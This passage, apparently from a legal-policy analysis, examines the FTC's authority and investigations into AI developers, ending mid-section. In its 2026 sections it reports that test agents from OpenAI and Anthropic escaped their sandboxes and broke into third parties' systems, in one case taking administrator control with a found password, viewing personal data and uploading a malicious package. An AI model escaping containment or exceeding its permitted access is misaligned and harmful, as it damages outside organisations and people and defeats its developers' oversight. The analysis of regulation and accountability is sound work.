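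A developer therefore cannot avoid liability just because the victim was not its customer. It is less clear whether Congress meant to protect large technology companies. The FTC would have a stronger case if it focused on people harmed through the hacked company, such as users whose passwords or files the agent reached. If the agent got in but took nothing and exposed nobody's data, the main loss would be what the company spent on investigating and repairing its systems, which is a real loss but an odd basis for a consumer protection case.

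The other two conditions look easier to meet. A developer could argue that the victim should have fixed its own security holes, and sometimes this would be fair, but a small firm can hardly prepare for the abilities of a model that nobody outside the developer has seen. As for benefits, a developer would emphasise the value of testing whether models can hack. The FTC would reply that the practice in question is testing without proper isolation, and that leaving out the isolation gives the public nothing extra except perhaps a quicker or cheaper test.

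**Does "likely to cause" cover a small chance of enormous harm?** The phrase matters for near misses and catastrophic risks. The FTC does not need it when an agent has already injured people, because the statute also covers practices that have caused injury. A practice with a one in 10,000 chance of injuring a million people has the same expected number of injuries as one that is certain to injure 100. The two practices are equally unfair if "likely" refers to the expected number of injuries, but if it refers to the probability alone, the FTC cannot act against the first one.

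In 2016 the FTC ruled against LabMD, a medical testing laboratory that had left a file on thousands of patients exposed on a file-sharing network. The commissioners held that a practice could be unfair if the possible injury was large, even if it was improbable. When LabMD asked the Eleventh Circuit to suspend the order during its appeal, the court doubted this reading because it thought the word "likely" in the statute could not reasonably include something with a low likelihood. In 2018 the court threw out the order because its demand for reasonable security was too vague to enforce, so it never settled whether a large but improbable injury is enough.

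An older case helps the FTC a little more. International Harvester made petrol tractors that could shoot hot fuel out of the tank when a farmer opened the cap. It knew about the hazard for years and did not warn people effectively. In 1984 the commissioners held that this was unfair, although there had been only about a dozen serious injuries among more than a million tractors. An AI developer that kept quiet about a rare but grave hazard would be doing something similar. But the commissioners had evidence that the fuel had burned farmers. A model that might one day help to cause a pandemic has no victims yet, so the FTC would have only test results and expert judgement, and a court would have to decide how much of that is evidence and how much is speculation. Under current law, the FTC would probably lose a case that rested only on a very small probability.

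**What if nobody can buy the model?** Section 5 covers practices "in or affecting commerce", and a break-in at a working business affects commerce whether or not the model is on sale, so the FTC could still argue unfairness. Its case may even be simpler for an unreleased model, because there are no present customers whose benefits a judge must weigh, though the developer will point to the future product's benefits. Deception is harder to show because companies seldom advertise models they have not released. The FTC would need a broader claim by the developer, such as that it tests all its models in sealed environments. If the model never affected anything outside the company and the developer never said anything relevant about it, the FTC doesn't have much of a case under either theory, even if the internal results were alarming.

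### Undisclosed steering and the July 2026 proposal

On 1 July 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Its two commissioners, both Republicans, had voted for it. In December 2025 Trump had given the FTC 90 days to issue the statement, as part of an effort to stop states regulating AI, and the proposal came almost four months late.

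According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the FTC quotes AI companies' own marketing as evidence that they offer the best answers their technology allows. Consumers therefore expect a model to aim at accuracy, and a company that deliberately trains it to aim at something else without telling them may be deceiving them. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that the FTC generally does not have the same concern about "hallucinations", the false statements that models produce because of technical limits. A company can protect itself by disclosing its aims, but the disclosure has to be prominent enough to change what users expect, so small print in the terms of service is not enough.

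A summary of the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warns that steering a model may be deceptive even if the company does it to comply with a state law. The FTC's main example was Colorado's AI law. EPIC called this backwards and argued that obeying a law written to protect consumers cannot deceive them. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the FTC of wrongly assuming that removing bias from a system makes it less accurate.

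The First Amendment objection goes further. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), those two groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about what to display as protected expression. They argue that choosing how a model answers is expression too, and that the FTC showed its own bias by naming "equity" as a suspect objective. They ask readers to imagine the same policy applied to newspapers that promise to report the truth. In Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller recalls that in 2004 the FTC declined to treat Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" as false advertising, because it would have had to judge the news itself.

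Moriarty (2026), who advised Khan at the FTC, reads the proposal more narrowly in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, as covering companies' claims about their models and not what the models produce. On this reading, a company could build a chatbot with any politics it liked, as long as it did not claim otherwise. This answers part of the constitutional objection. But if selling a chatbot implies a promise of neutrality, every company with a point of view must publish a disclaimer, which the three groups regard as compelled speech. Moriarty also thinks the proposal conflicts with the FTC's own precedent. In the Harvester case, the FTC refused to treat a company's silence as deception, because almost any silence could then count.

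The proposal could also affect safety training, though none of these objections is mainly about safety. A developer that trains a model to refuse questions about making pathogens has put its own objective ahead of the user's, but an open refusal deceives nobody. A developer might also train a model to give vague or incomplete answers to such questions, because a flat refusal would show an attacker where the useful information lies. On a literal reading, that is undisclosed steering, but a general warning that the model holds back dangerous information would probably be enough, and most customers presumably expect something of the kind. The bigger worry is that the FTC would have discretion over which objectives to challenge. As the three groups explain, developers cannot turn a raw model into a usable product without choosing which behaviour to reward, so the agency could always find a choice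 to question.

Under this theory, though, an investigator could obtain unusually revealing records. To find out what goals a developer had trained a model to pursue, the FTC could demand the guidelines for human raters, the reward criteria and the hidden instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Moriarty lists other expectations to which the FTC could apply the same reasoning, such as users' belief that their data is secure. Users might also expect an agent not to attack other people's computers while it works for them. But the proposal targets deliberate design, so it would not cover a model that picked up a harmful goal by accident, much as it does not cover a hallucination, unless the developer had misrepresented how likely such a failure was.

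The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as proposed at the end of August 2026, a month after comments closed. Even a final version would only describe how the FTC interprets Section 5, and a court would not have to agree.

### From fake reviews to rogue agents

The FTC's leaders have changed their minds about AI, or at least their emphasis, more than once. In September 2024, under Khan, the agency announced Operation AI Comply, a group of cases against companies that used AI to mislead people. Morgan Lewis' *FTC Moves to Expand AI Deployment Oversight with Operation AI Comply* (2024) describes several sellers who had promised customers an income from AI-powered online shops. Another target, DoNotPay, had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". These cases were about what sellers had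 told buyers, and the Republican commissioners supported them. Andrew Ferguson, then one of those commissioners, explained his vote for the DoNotPay case in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024).

The exception was Rytr, which sold a writing assistant with more than 40 functions, including one that drafted customer reviews. Some subscribers had used it to produce tens of thousands of reviews. The FTC argued that Rytr had given its users the means to deceive others and that offering the function was unfair, but it did not accuse Rytr itself of lying. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering the function. According to Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*, this was the only case in the sweep that the commissioners did not approve unanimously. They split three to two along party lines.

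*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) objected that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils, paper and printers. The FTC had not identified any published false review written with Rytr. Ferguson accepted that a company can be liable for supplying a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses, but only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. His example was a clockmaker that licensed its famous trademark to another firm, knew that the firm was using it to cheat buyers, and did nothing. His colleague Melissa Holyoak objected to the unfairness charge, arguing that unfairness requires "proof – not speculation – of harm" (quoted in Hogan Lovells, *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*).

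The dissenters soon had a majority. Trump made Ferguson chairman in January 2025, and in July the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous administration and all FTC final orders, and to seek changes to any order that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC set the Rytr order aside under that instruction in December 2025. Hogan Lovells found that the agency had reopened a decision on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, nearly always to modify an order rather than cancel it.

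The reasoning matters more for AI safety than what happened to one review-writing tool. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, Ferguson and Mark Meador, the other remaining commissioner, found that the complaint had not shown that Rytr caused or was likely to cause any injury. They added that consumers benefit from new tools even though almost all tools have illegal uses. The FTC also promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive people about what their AI can do. DiResta calls this a "dual approach", and most of the AI cases he describes from the following months concerned marketing.

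After the hacking incidents, at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Ferguson rejected the idea that an AI agent could take the blame for what it did. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", he said, nobody asks what to do about the tool. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026) gives the same message, that the people who use the tool are accountable. Ferguson did not want new laws yet, or detailed European-style rules. But he said that "audit trails tell the real story", which Zweifel-Keegan takes to mean that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised an agent to do what. Within days, news reports confirmed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

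Part of this is easy to reconcile with Rytr. Ferguson had refused to blame a toolmaker for what strangers might do with its product, but in the hacking incidents the developers were running the models themselves, and a company is responsible for how it uses its own product.

The comparison with a tool is less helpful when the tool does something nobody told it to do, which is what made the incidents alarming. Ferguson would then need to explain what the company did wrong, and the natural answer is that it was careless. That would be an unfairness claim, for which his own commission has demanded well-supported evidence of injury. He could provide that evidence for a hack with identifiable victims, but not easily for an agent that escaped and did no damage. In that case, the developer would cite the Rytr order and the Action Plan's warning against theories that burden innovation.

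Ferguson's record on chatbots is also uneven. In a dissent that Moriarty discusses, he objected to a complaint against Snap over its chatbot, My AI, and said that the complaint's reading of Section 5 conflicted with the First Amendment. The July 2026 proposal applies Section 5 to how companies shape their models' answers. There may be a good distinction between the two that outsiders can't see, because the complaint is not public. Ferguson has not had to defend any such distinction against a dissenting colleague, because the commission has no Democrats left.

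Cases involving agents that customers run are harder still. If a customer's agent breaks into a bank's systems, the developer is liable under Ferguson's 2024 test only if it knew or had reason to know that the customer would use the agent unlawfully. An internal evaluation in which the model repeatedly escaped its test environment would be strong evidence that the developer knew about the danger, but not that it knew about this customer. Ferguson would have to decide whether knowing that a product is dangerous is enough. If it is, developers that test their models thoroughly will create evidence against themselves. Those that skip the tests can say they had no reason to know, unless the FTC can persuade a court that skipping them was itself unfair.

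## What did earlier FTC inquiries ask AI companies, and what became public?

Three years before the hacking incidents, the FTC sent OpenAI a CID that asked how the company checked its models for danger. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November. The *Washington Post* published a leaked, partly redacted copy of the CID on 13 July 2023. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, it is 20 pages long and contains 49 questions and requests for 17 categories of documents.

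According to Mintz's *The FTC's Investigation of OpenAI* (2023), the FTC was investigating whether OpenAI had "engaged in unfair or deceptive privacy or data security practices", and whether it had treated consumers unfairly or deceptively in ways that put them at risk of harm, "including reputational harm". The FTC also meant to decide whether to seek money from the company, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The published copy was incomplete, lacking, for example, the FTC's definition of a "Large Language Model", the kind of model behind ChatGPT.

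### The questions to OpenAI

Several law firms summarised the document for their clients. The fullest summary is ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*, and Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz lists the questions by heading. Between them they show these main lines of inquiry:

- **Training data:** where OpenAI got its data, whether it scraped websites or bought from third parties, how it vetted the material, and how it removed personal information.
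- **Model development:** how the company trained each model, who took part, and how it retrained a model to produce a new version.
- **Human feedback:** how OpenAI used "reinforcement learning through human feedback", in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer, and how it supervised those people.
- **Risk assessment before release:** the policies and procedures by which staff judged risk and safety before a new product went out.
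- **False statements about people:** how OpenAI tested whether its models would say things about real individuals that were "false, misleading, or disparaging", and what it did about complaints.
- **Security:** how many people a bug in March 2023 had affected, when some users could see the titles of other users' chats and some payment details. The FTC also wanted every known case of prompt injection, in which someone words an input so that the model ignores its instructions.
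- **Marketing:** every advertisement or public statement about what the products could do and how accurate they were, and any research into what consumers understood.

Most of this was familiar to the FTC, which has brought scores of data security cases, but the questions about reputation were less so. The Regulatory Review's *OpenAI Investigation Puts AI Companies on Notice* (2023) connects them to hallucinations, and to a lawsuit filed the month before the leak by a Georgia radio host whom ChatGPT had allegedly accused of embezzlement. Mintz found a precedent in a 2002 case against the drug company Eli Lilly, which had allegedly disclosed the email addresses of more than 600 people taking the antidepressant Prozac. The precedent is not close, because Lilly allegedly leaked true information that its customers had given it, while ChatGPT allegedly made up a claim about a man who might never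 have used it.

### How far the FTC asked about safety

The question about risk assessment before release dealt most directly with safety testing. A full answer would have described who reviewed a model, what they looked for and who could stop a launch. Other questions also concerned safety. They covered human feedback and retraining, which OpenAI used to make its models behave better, and prompt injection, which attackers used to undo that work.

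The FTC asked about weapons only indirectly. It asked OpenAI for complaints about specific instances in which the company's products had caused the "safety challenges" listed in its March 2023 system card for GPT-4. According to ArentFox Schiff, the list included hallucination, disinformation, job losses, cyberattacks and the spread of conventional and unconventional weapons.

Asking for complaints is a sensible way to learn about faulty products, but a poor way to learn about dangerous ones. Someone who used a chatbot to plan an attack would not report it to OpenAI, and a company tester who found that the model gave useful advice on pathogens would file a test result instead of a complaint. The FTC might still have obtained such results in the answer on pre-release assessment, depending on how much detail FTC staff insisted on.

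None of the summaries mentions a question about the results of dangerous-capability evaluations, models acting outside human control, or protecting a model's weights from theft. The missing pages might have contained one, but I doubt it, because the FTC had told OpenAI that it was investigating privacy and reputation, and none of these topics fits easily under either. Unreleased models also seem to have been largely outside the inquiry, since Alston & Bird describes the main question on training data as covering the products that OpenAI had "made available". OpenAI did not publish a safety framework until that December, so the FTC could not have checked the company's conduct against one.

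The law firm ArentFox Schiff thought the FTC asked about safety both to educate itself about a new industry and to collect material for a case, either answers that contradicted OpenAI's public statements or evidence that the models injured people. The firm suggested that the FTC might bring a case over a tool that made data breaches easy for anyone, on the theory that OpenAI had supplied the means for others to break the law. The agency used that theory against Rytr a year later but has since set aside the order, so such a case looks much less likely now than it did in 2023.

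### The leak and Senator Cruz's objections

ArentFox Schiff called the leak "extraordinary", given how well the FTC had kept such investigations secret. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded the same day. According to Akin's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023), he called the leak "disappointing", promised to cooperate and said "we are confident we follow the law".

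The main political objection came from Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate committee that oversees the FTC. In a letter of 11 September 2023 to Lina Khan, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2023) posted on its website, he wrote that the FTC was pursuing theories that "exceed the agency's statutory authority". He made several separate arguments for this:

- AI is a tool that cannot break the law without a user, and the FTC had traditionally pursued harm from a product's use and not its design. Cruz compared the demand to regulating the design of mobile phones in order to enforce the do-not-call registry.
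- By asking about the content of training data and about "disinformation", the FTC was heading towards policing speech that the Constitution protects.
- The questions about prompt injection told OpenAI to "snitch" on users who had found ways round its filters.

Cruz also asked Khan whether, before sending the demand, the FTC had evidence giving it reason to believe that OpenAI had violated Section 5. The law does not require such evidence at that early stage. OpenAI plainly had relevant information, which is enough for a CID. A court applying *Morton Salt* would probably have enforced most of the demand.

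His point about speech is stronger, though it bears more on what the FTC may eventually forbid than on what it may ask. Public Knowledge and its allies made much the same objection in 2026, when a Republican commission proposed to treat undisclosed steering of a model's answers as deception. Cruz was partly right about prompt injection. To judge a company's defences, an agency has to know what attacks they faced, but it has no obvious need to know who the users were.

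Cruz also asked who had signed the demand, whether the commissioners had voted on it, and how it had leaked. The resolution that now covers AI investigations dates from that November, so the FTC must have relied on an earlier one.

### How the OpenAI investigation ended

The FTC seems never to have announced an outcome, or even said whether the investigation is over. This is common, because many investigations do not lead to a case. The agency closes them when a company's answers satisfy it, sometimes with a public letter but often without one. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that OpenAI did nothing wrong. The staff might have found no violation, found one that was not worth a lawsuit, or lost interest under new leadership. If the investigation was still open in July 2025, it also fell under the White House's instruction to review investigations begun before Trump took office.

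In March 2025, Wayne asked for the FTC's whole investigative file on OpenAI in *FTC Investigation of OpenAI* (2025), a request posted on the public records site MuckRock. The FTC acknowledged the request and later sent an update, but MuckRock's page shows no records from the file. Wayne had little chance of getting OpenAI's answers, since material the FTC obtains through a civil investigative demand (CID) is exempt from such requests.

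When news of the investigation broke, Patrick K. Lin wrote in The Regulatory Review that it could bring "an unparalleled level of disclosure" from OpenAI, which had said little about how it built ChatGPT. He noted that the FTC may publish parts of what it collects when that serves the public interest. He also called the list of questions a rough checklist of the practices the agency expected from AI companies. That idea has held up better than his hope for disclosure, since any developer could read the 49 questions and see which records it should keep.

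When the FTC ordered OpenAI and other companies to report on their companion chatbots in 2025, it told any company that had already provided the same information under an earlier CID to identify that CID and the relevant documents. FTC staff can therefore go back to the 2023 material, if OpenAI supplied it, but nobody outside the agency can.

### The AI partnerships study

In January 2024 the FTC used its Section 6(b) power to conduct studies to order five companies to explain three partnerships. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had each invested in Anthropic. Press reports put these investments at about $13.75 billion, $8 billion and $2.55 billion, respectively. The three investors are also cloud providers, which rent out the computing power that developers need to train and run models.

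This was an inquiry into competition. Its five requests covered the agreements and the reasons for them, each partner's influence over the other's decisions, the effect on competitors, the market for computing power and other inputs, and what the companies had told other governments. The FTC asked about decisions to launch products, but not about safety testing of those products.

Staff published their findings in January 2025 as the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Some of these were new and fairly specific:

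- At least one agreement in effect stopped the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before it was available on its partner's cloud.
- One cloud provider had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them.
- Engineers from one company could embed with teams at the other and spend most of their time there. One company described these employees as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.
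- One provider saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models could compete.

Readers cannot tell which company did any of this. To protect the companies' secrets, staff wrote "at least one partnership" where they knew the name, and redacted many of the quotations. In one passage, they report that an agreement gave the cloud provider input on something, but redact what it was. Readers can learn that one of Microsoft, Amazon and Google had a say in how a frontier developer ran its business, but not which one.

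The study matters for safety investigations because it showed that a developer's partners can also hold relevant information. If a cloud provider has seen a developer's model specifications, training methods, and processes for testing and deploying models, an FTC lawyer who doubts the developer's account could get a second one from the provider.

Andrew Ferguson, then a minority commissioner, voted to publish the staff report. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, conceded that some of the material was already public but thought the companies' own documents added "valuable insights". He objected to the staff's discussion of how the partnerships might affect competition in future, and advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He argued that a one-year study of three deals could not support broad conclusions.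 Staff had acknowledged that a full analysis of competition was beyond their scope.

### The companion chatbot study

On 11 September 2025 the FTC, now under Ferguson, opened a study of chatbots that act as companions. All three commissioners voted in favour. The FTC sent orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (FTC, 2025). These represent six corporate groups, since Meta owns Instagram. Anthropic did not receive an order.

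Commissioners Mark Meador and Melissa Holyoak were worried mainly about children. Meador cited Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Holyoak mentioned reports that employees might have warned their own companies about releasing companion chatbots without enough protection for young users (The Washington Times, 2025).

The FTC asked about safety in far more detail than it had in 2023. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to answer, with an official swearing to the response, and generally covered the period since the start of 2022. It extended to products that a company was still developing or planned to deploy. For each version of a chatbot, the company had to provide:

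- the harms it had looked for before release, and the metrics and thresholds it had used to decide whether the version was good enough;
- how it had trained, tested and red-teamed the underlying model, if it had built the model itself (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses);
- every safeguard it had considered or tested, and why it had rejected the ones it did not use;
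- the job titles and expertise of the people who did the assessment, and the job title of whoever approved the release.

The FTC also asked for monthly revenue, the length of users' sessions and the reasons for design changes that kept people talking for longer. Staff could compare this information with the rejected safeguards to see whether a company had turned down a protection that would have lost it users.

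In 2023 the FTC had asked OpenAI mostly for policies and procedures, which a company can write to look good. A question about rejected safeguards is harder to answer comfortably, because it leads to specific occasions when someone proposed a fix and was turned down. If Holyoak was right about the ignored warnings, they would turn up there. Little in these questions is specific to children or companionship. Most of them would also work in a study of dangerous capabilities if "help in making a biological weapon" replaced harm to young users.

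No report had appeared by early December 2026. Ferguson told MLex (2026) in June that he expected one "sometime next year" (2027), and that such studies usually take about five years. He had picked only a few firms so that he could publish before the industry changed beyond recognition. He also said the companies' data was already arriving. This was about nine months after the orders, so their 45-day deadline was evidently flexible.

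Ferguson hopes the report will help legislators who have had to rely on anecdotes and high-profile cases. By June 2026, more than 35 states had already introduced or passed restrictions on companion chatbots, and at least seven had passed rules on how the chatbots deal with minors. Ferguson also intends to use the companies' answers to work out what consumers expect of chatbots, which would help him judge whether the companies' claims are false. A study can therefore provide the groundwork for a deception case even if the FTC suspected no one when it began.

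### What the public got from each

The public saw the questions in the CID to OpenAI only because someone broke the rules by leaking them, and it has not seen the answers. The partnerships study made both questions and answers public, though with the names removed from many of the answers. For the companion study, the FTC published its order the day the study began but has not yet published any results.

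A study is clearly the better way to inform the public, but leaving companies unnamed does more harm when the subject is safety than when it is competition. Suppose staff had found that one of six developers released a model after it failed a test of whether it would help with biological weapons, and reported that "at least one company" had done so. A legislator could use that sentence to argue for mandatory testing, but a hospital choosing between developers could not use it, and an outside biologist could not check whether the test was any good. The other five developers would also come under suspicion.

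A CID can lead to a complaint that describes one named company's records, but if the FTC does not sue, as seems to have happened with OpenAI, the public may learn nothing from several years of work. FTC staff may have concluded that OpenAI's safety assessments were excellent or that they were thin, and a reader in 2026 cannot tell which.

Timing is a problem for both. The companies in the partnerships study stopped supplying information in September 2024, and staff published four months later, which is quick for the FTC. The companion report will probably come out more than a year after the orders, by which time the companies will have replaced many of the chatbots it describes. The delay matters less for a report on how companies make decisions, since those habits outlast individual models, but it matters a great deal for finding out whether a particular model is dangerous while people are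 still using it.

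## What is the FTC demanding from OpenAI and Anthropic in its 2026 safety investigation?

In 2023 the FTC asked OpenAI about exposed chat titles and false statements about real people. In September 2026 it confirmed a new investigation that also covered Anthropic. By then, the public was worried about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' computers during testing by their developers.

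### The break-ins

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 agents took part. Reuters later reported that OpenAI's agents had probed the site in May.

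The probing in May could interest an FTC lawyer more than the size of the attack. If OpenAI's staff noticed it at the time and continued the same tests, they ignored a warning, which would help the FTC argue that the company was careless. If they found it only later, in old logs, the complaint would be that nobody was monitoring the tests. The dates on OpenAI's internal messages would show when staff first knew.

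Anthropic found its own incidents in late July, when a competitor's disclosure prompted it to review transcripts of earlier tests. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that three Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error in tests it ran with an outside partner had left the machines online. The earliest break-in was in April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

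By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

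Anthropic gave more detail in October, when it published its S-1, the registration statement a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before first selling shares to the public. The sessions had lasted between 10 and 34 hours, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026). In one session, while working on a task that could not be completed, an early version of a model found a stored password, took administrator control of a third party's system, changed settings and viewed one person's personal data. Almazora calls these failures previously undisclosed, but they appear to be the four incidents Anthropic had already reported, described in more detail.

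The loss of one person's data could matter a lot in an unfairness case, even though it is small compared with the damage people fear from rogue AI. The FTC has to show an injury to consumers, and a hacked company may not count as a consumer.

Anthropic says it notified everyone affected. It also suspended some of its cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, in which models learn by trial and reward. These pauses protect outsiders, but Anthropic will learn less about what its models can do while they last.

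*Axios* reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential incidents, some of which the public had not heard about. Many could be false alarms. Two days later, as Walker notes, OpenAI halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had performed poorly in safety testing.

In the Anthropic cases, the victims either did not know they had been hacked or learned it from Anthropic, so the company's logs were the main record of what had happened. An agency that can demand those logs can check the company's account of a break-in, which the hacked organisation may not be able to do.

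### From the summer to the October demands

FTC officials have given somewhat inconsistent accounts of when the investigation began. A spokesperson told reporters it began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On 30 September, a senior official told the *New York Post* that Ferguson had started it "a few weeks ago". Officials also said it began before the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI had disclosed ten weeks earlier.

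If the last point is right, the FTC must have begun with some other concern. BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the official who spoke to Reuters said only that Ferguson was already concerned about the companies and that the hack made the matter more urgent. The FTC might have started with a more ordinary inquiry into privacy or marketing and added the break-ins later, which would fit the range of documents it demanded.

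The investigation became public on 30 September, a day after the White House commitments, when the *New York Post* reported it and the FTC confirmed it. On 29 September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, accusing it of "knowingly employing an unfair business practice". If that case survives the early motions, the group's lawyers could seek some of the same logs through court discovery.

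The FTC sent its CIDs to OpenAI and Anthropic on Wednesday 14 October. A spokesperson confirmed them to CBS News and declined to comment further. OpenAI replied that it would "engage constructively with the FTC". Stanciuc (2026) notes in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that the first reports included no statement from Anthropic.

On 26 October the FTC went further and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency's spokesperson told Curi (2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*) that individuals at other AI companies had also received such demands, but gave no details. The names of the Anthropic executives are not public.

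No petition to quash, transcript, finding or newly named recipient seems to have become public by early December. A company that received a demand on 14 October had until about 3 November to file a petition, unless officials gave it more time. Petitions are public, so OpenAI and Anthropic have probably either complied or obtained extensions while they negotiate with FTC staff. Extensions seem likelier, since such talks can last for months. The lack of public news is therefore weak evidence of how much the companies have handed over.

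### What the FTC asked for

The text of the demands is not public, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from one unnamed person. That person told Curi (2026), for *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, that each demand is more than 50 pages long and that the FTC wants documents about four subjects:

- security incidents;
- safeguarding practices;
- marketing materials;
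- privacy policies.

The FTC has confirmed that it sent the demands and is looking for possible consumer protection violations, but it has not published a list of subjects. Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that the FTC was seeking material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. This description is less detailed than the anonymous account but is better evidence, since investors can sue a company that misleads them in a registration statement. The two descriptions agree well enough that the unnamed source was probably right.

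The mix of subjects suggests that the FTC is keeping both deception and unfairness open as legal theories. Privacy is the subject most familiar to the agency, and would let it bring a conventional case if the newer theories failed.

The demands are more than twice as long as the 20-page CID that OpenAI received in 2023, but definitions and instructions fill much of any CID, so the change in subject matters more than the added length. In 2023 the FTC asked mainly about products that OpenAI had released. Several of the 2026 break-ins happened during tests of unreleased models, so a request for records of security incidents should produce documents about models that customers had never used.

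Neither description mentions evaluations of whether a model could help make a biological weapon, or decisions such as the one to halt GPT-6.1 Astra. "Safeguarding practices" and "product safety" are broad enough to include both, but whether they do depends on the exact wording and on what FTC staff concede in negotiations. A developer's lawyers could reasonably argue that a request about security incidents does not cover a biology test in which nothing went wrong.

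The FTC will also need technical staff to interpret the answers, because a lawyer working alone could easily miss what matters in the logs of more than 1,000 agents. The agency's technology office was hiring for the investigation, after the agency had dismissed some of the technical staff who joined under Lina Khan, according to 杨 in *美FTC被曝加大对Anthropic、OpenAI等AI巨头调查力度*, a Chinese-language report that draws largely on the *New York Post*.

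Testimony could partly make up for a shortage of experts. FTC staff can ask an executive under oath when the company first knew about a break-in and who decided what to tell the public. These questions require less technical knowledge, and the answers bear directly on whether the company deceived the public.

### Why METR's inclusion matters

The FTC also plans to demand information from METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models for dangerous abilities. An FTC official confirmed that the investigation extended to METR, which *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) calls "a prominent safety watchdog". It is not publicly known whether METR has received a demand. In October, Curi's source said that demands to third-party AI organisations would come later.

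METR makes much more sense as a witness in a consumer protection investigation than as its subject, because it sells nothing to the public and so has no customers to deceive. An evaluator has its own test results and notes on what access a developer granted or refused. It may also have emails in which the developer asked for changes to a draft report. A private confidentiality agreement would not excuse it from handing these over.

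In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compared this to regulators sometimes placing supervisors inside banks. If Anthropic does this, the FTC will be able to question people outside the company who have first-hand knowledge of its unreleased models.

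Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the comparison between METR and bank supervisors is badly wrong because METR has too few staff, is not independent enough, and has no authority over Anthropic except what Anthropic could withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

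A CID would partly answer the point about authority, since Anthropic cannot withdraw the FTC's power to ask questions. The point about independence is harder to answer. If METR's staff are close to Anthropic's, the FTC should give METR's account less weight as a check on Anthropic's. The ties could even become part of a case against a developer, rather than METR, if the developer advertised an evaluation as independent and left out a connection that customers would have wanted to know about.

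A demand to METR might also make outside evaluation less candid. Developers give evaluators access voluntarily, and a developer that expects the FTC to collect an evaluator's notes may grant less access, or have its lawyers commission the work in the hope of claiming privilege. Evaluators might write less down. A small non-profit would also have to pay lawyers to answer a demand that a large developer could handle easily.

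However, the developer usually already has the evaluator's report, so the FTC can get it without contacting METR. An evaluator's findings are also more useful to the public if a developer cannot hide them. A request for the results of particular tests would probably do little harm, but a request for METR's internal discussions, funding and contacts with other groups would resemble the demand that Media Matters fought, and evaluators would reasonably see it as a warning. The FTC's public explanations have been about the developers and give little idea of which kind of request it intends to make.

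### What Anthropic told investors

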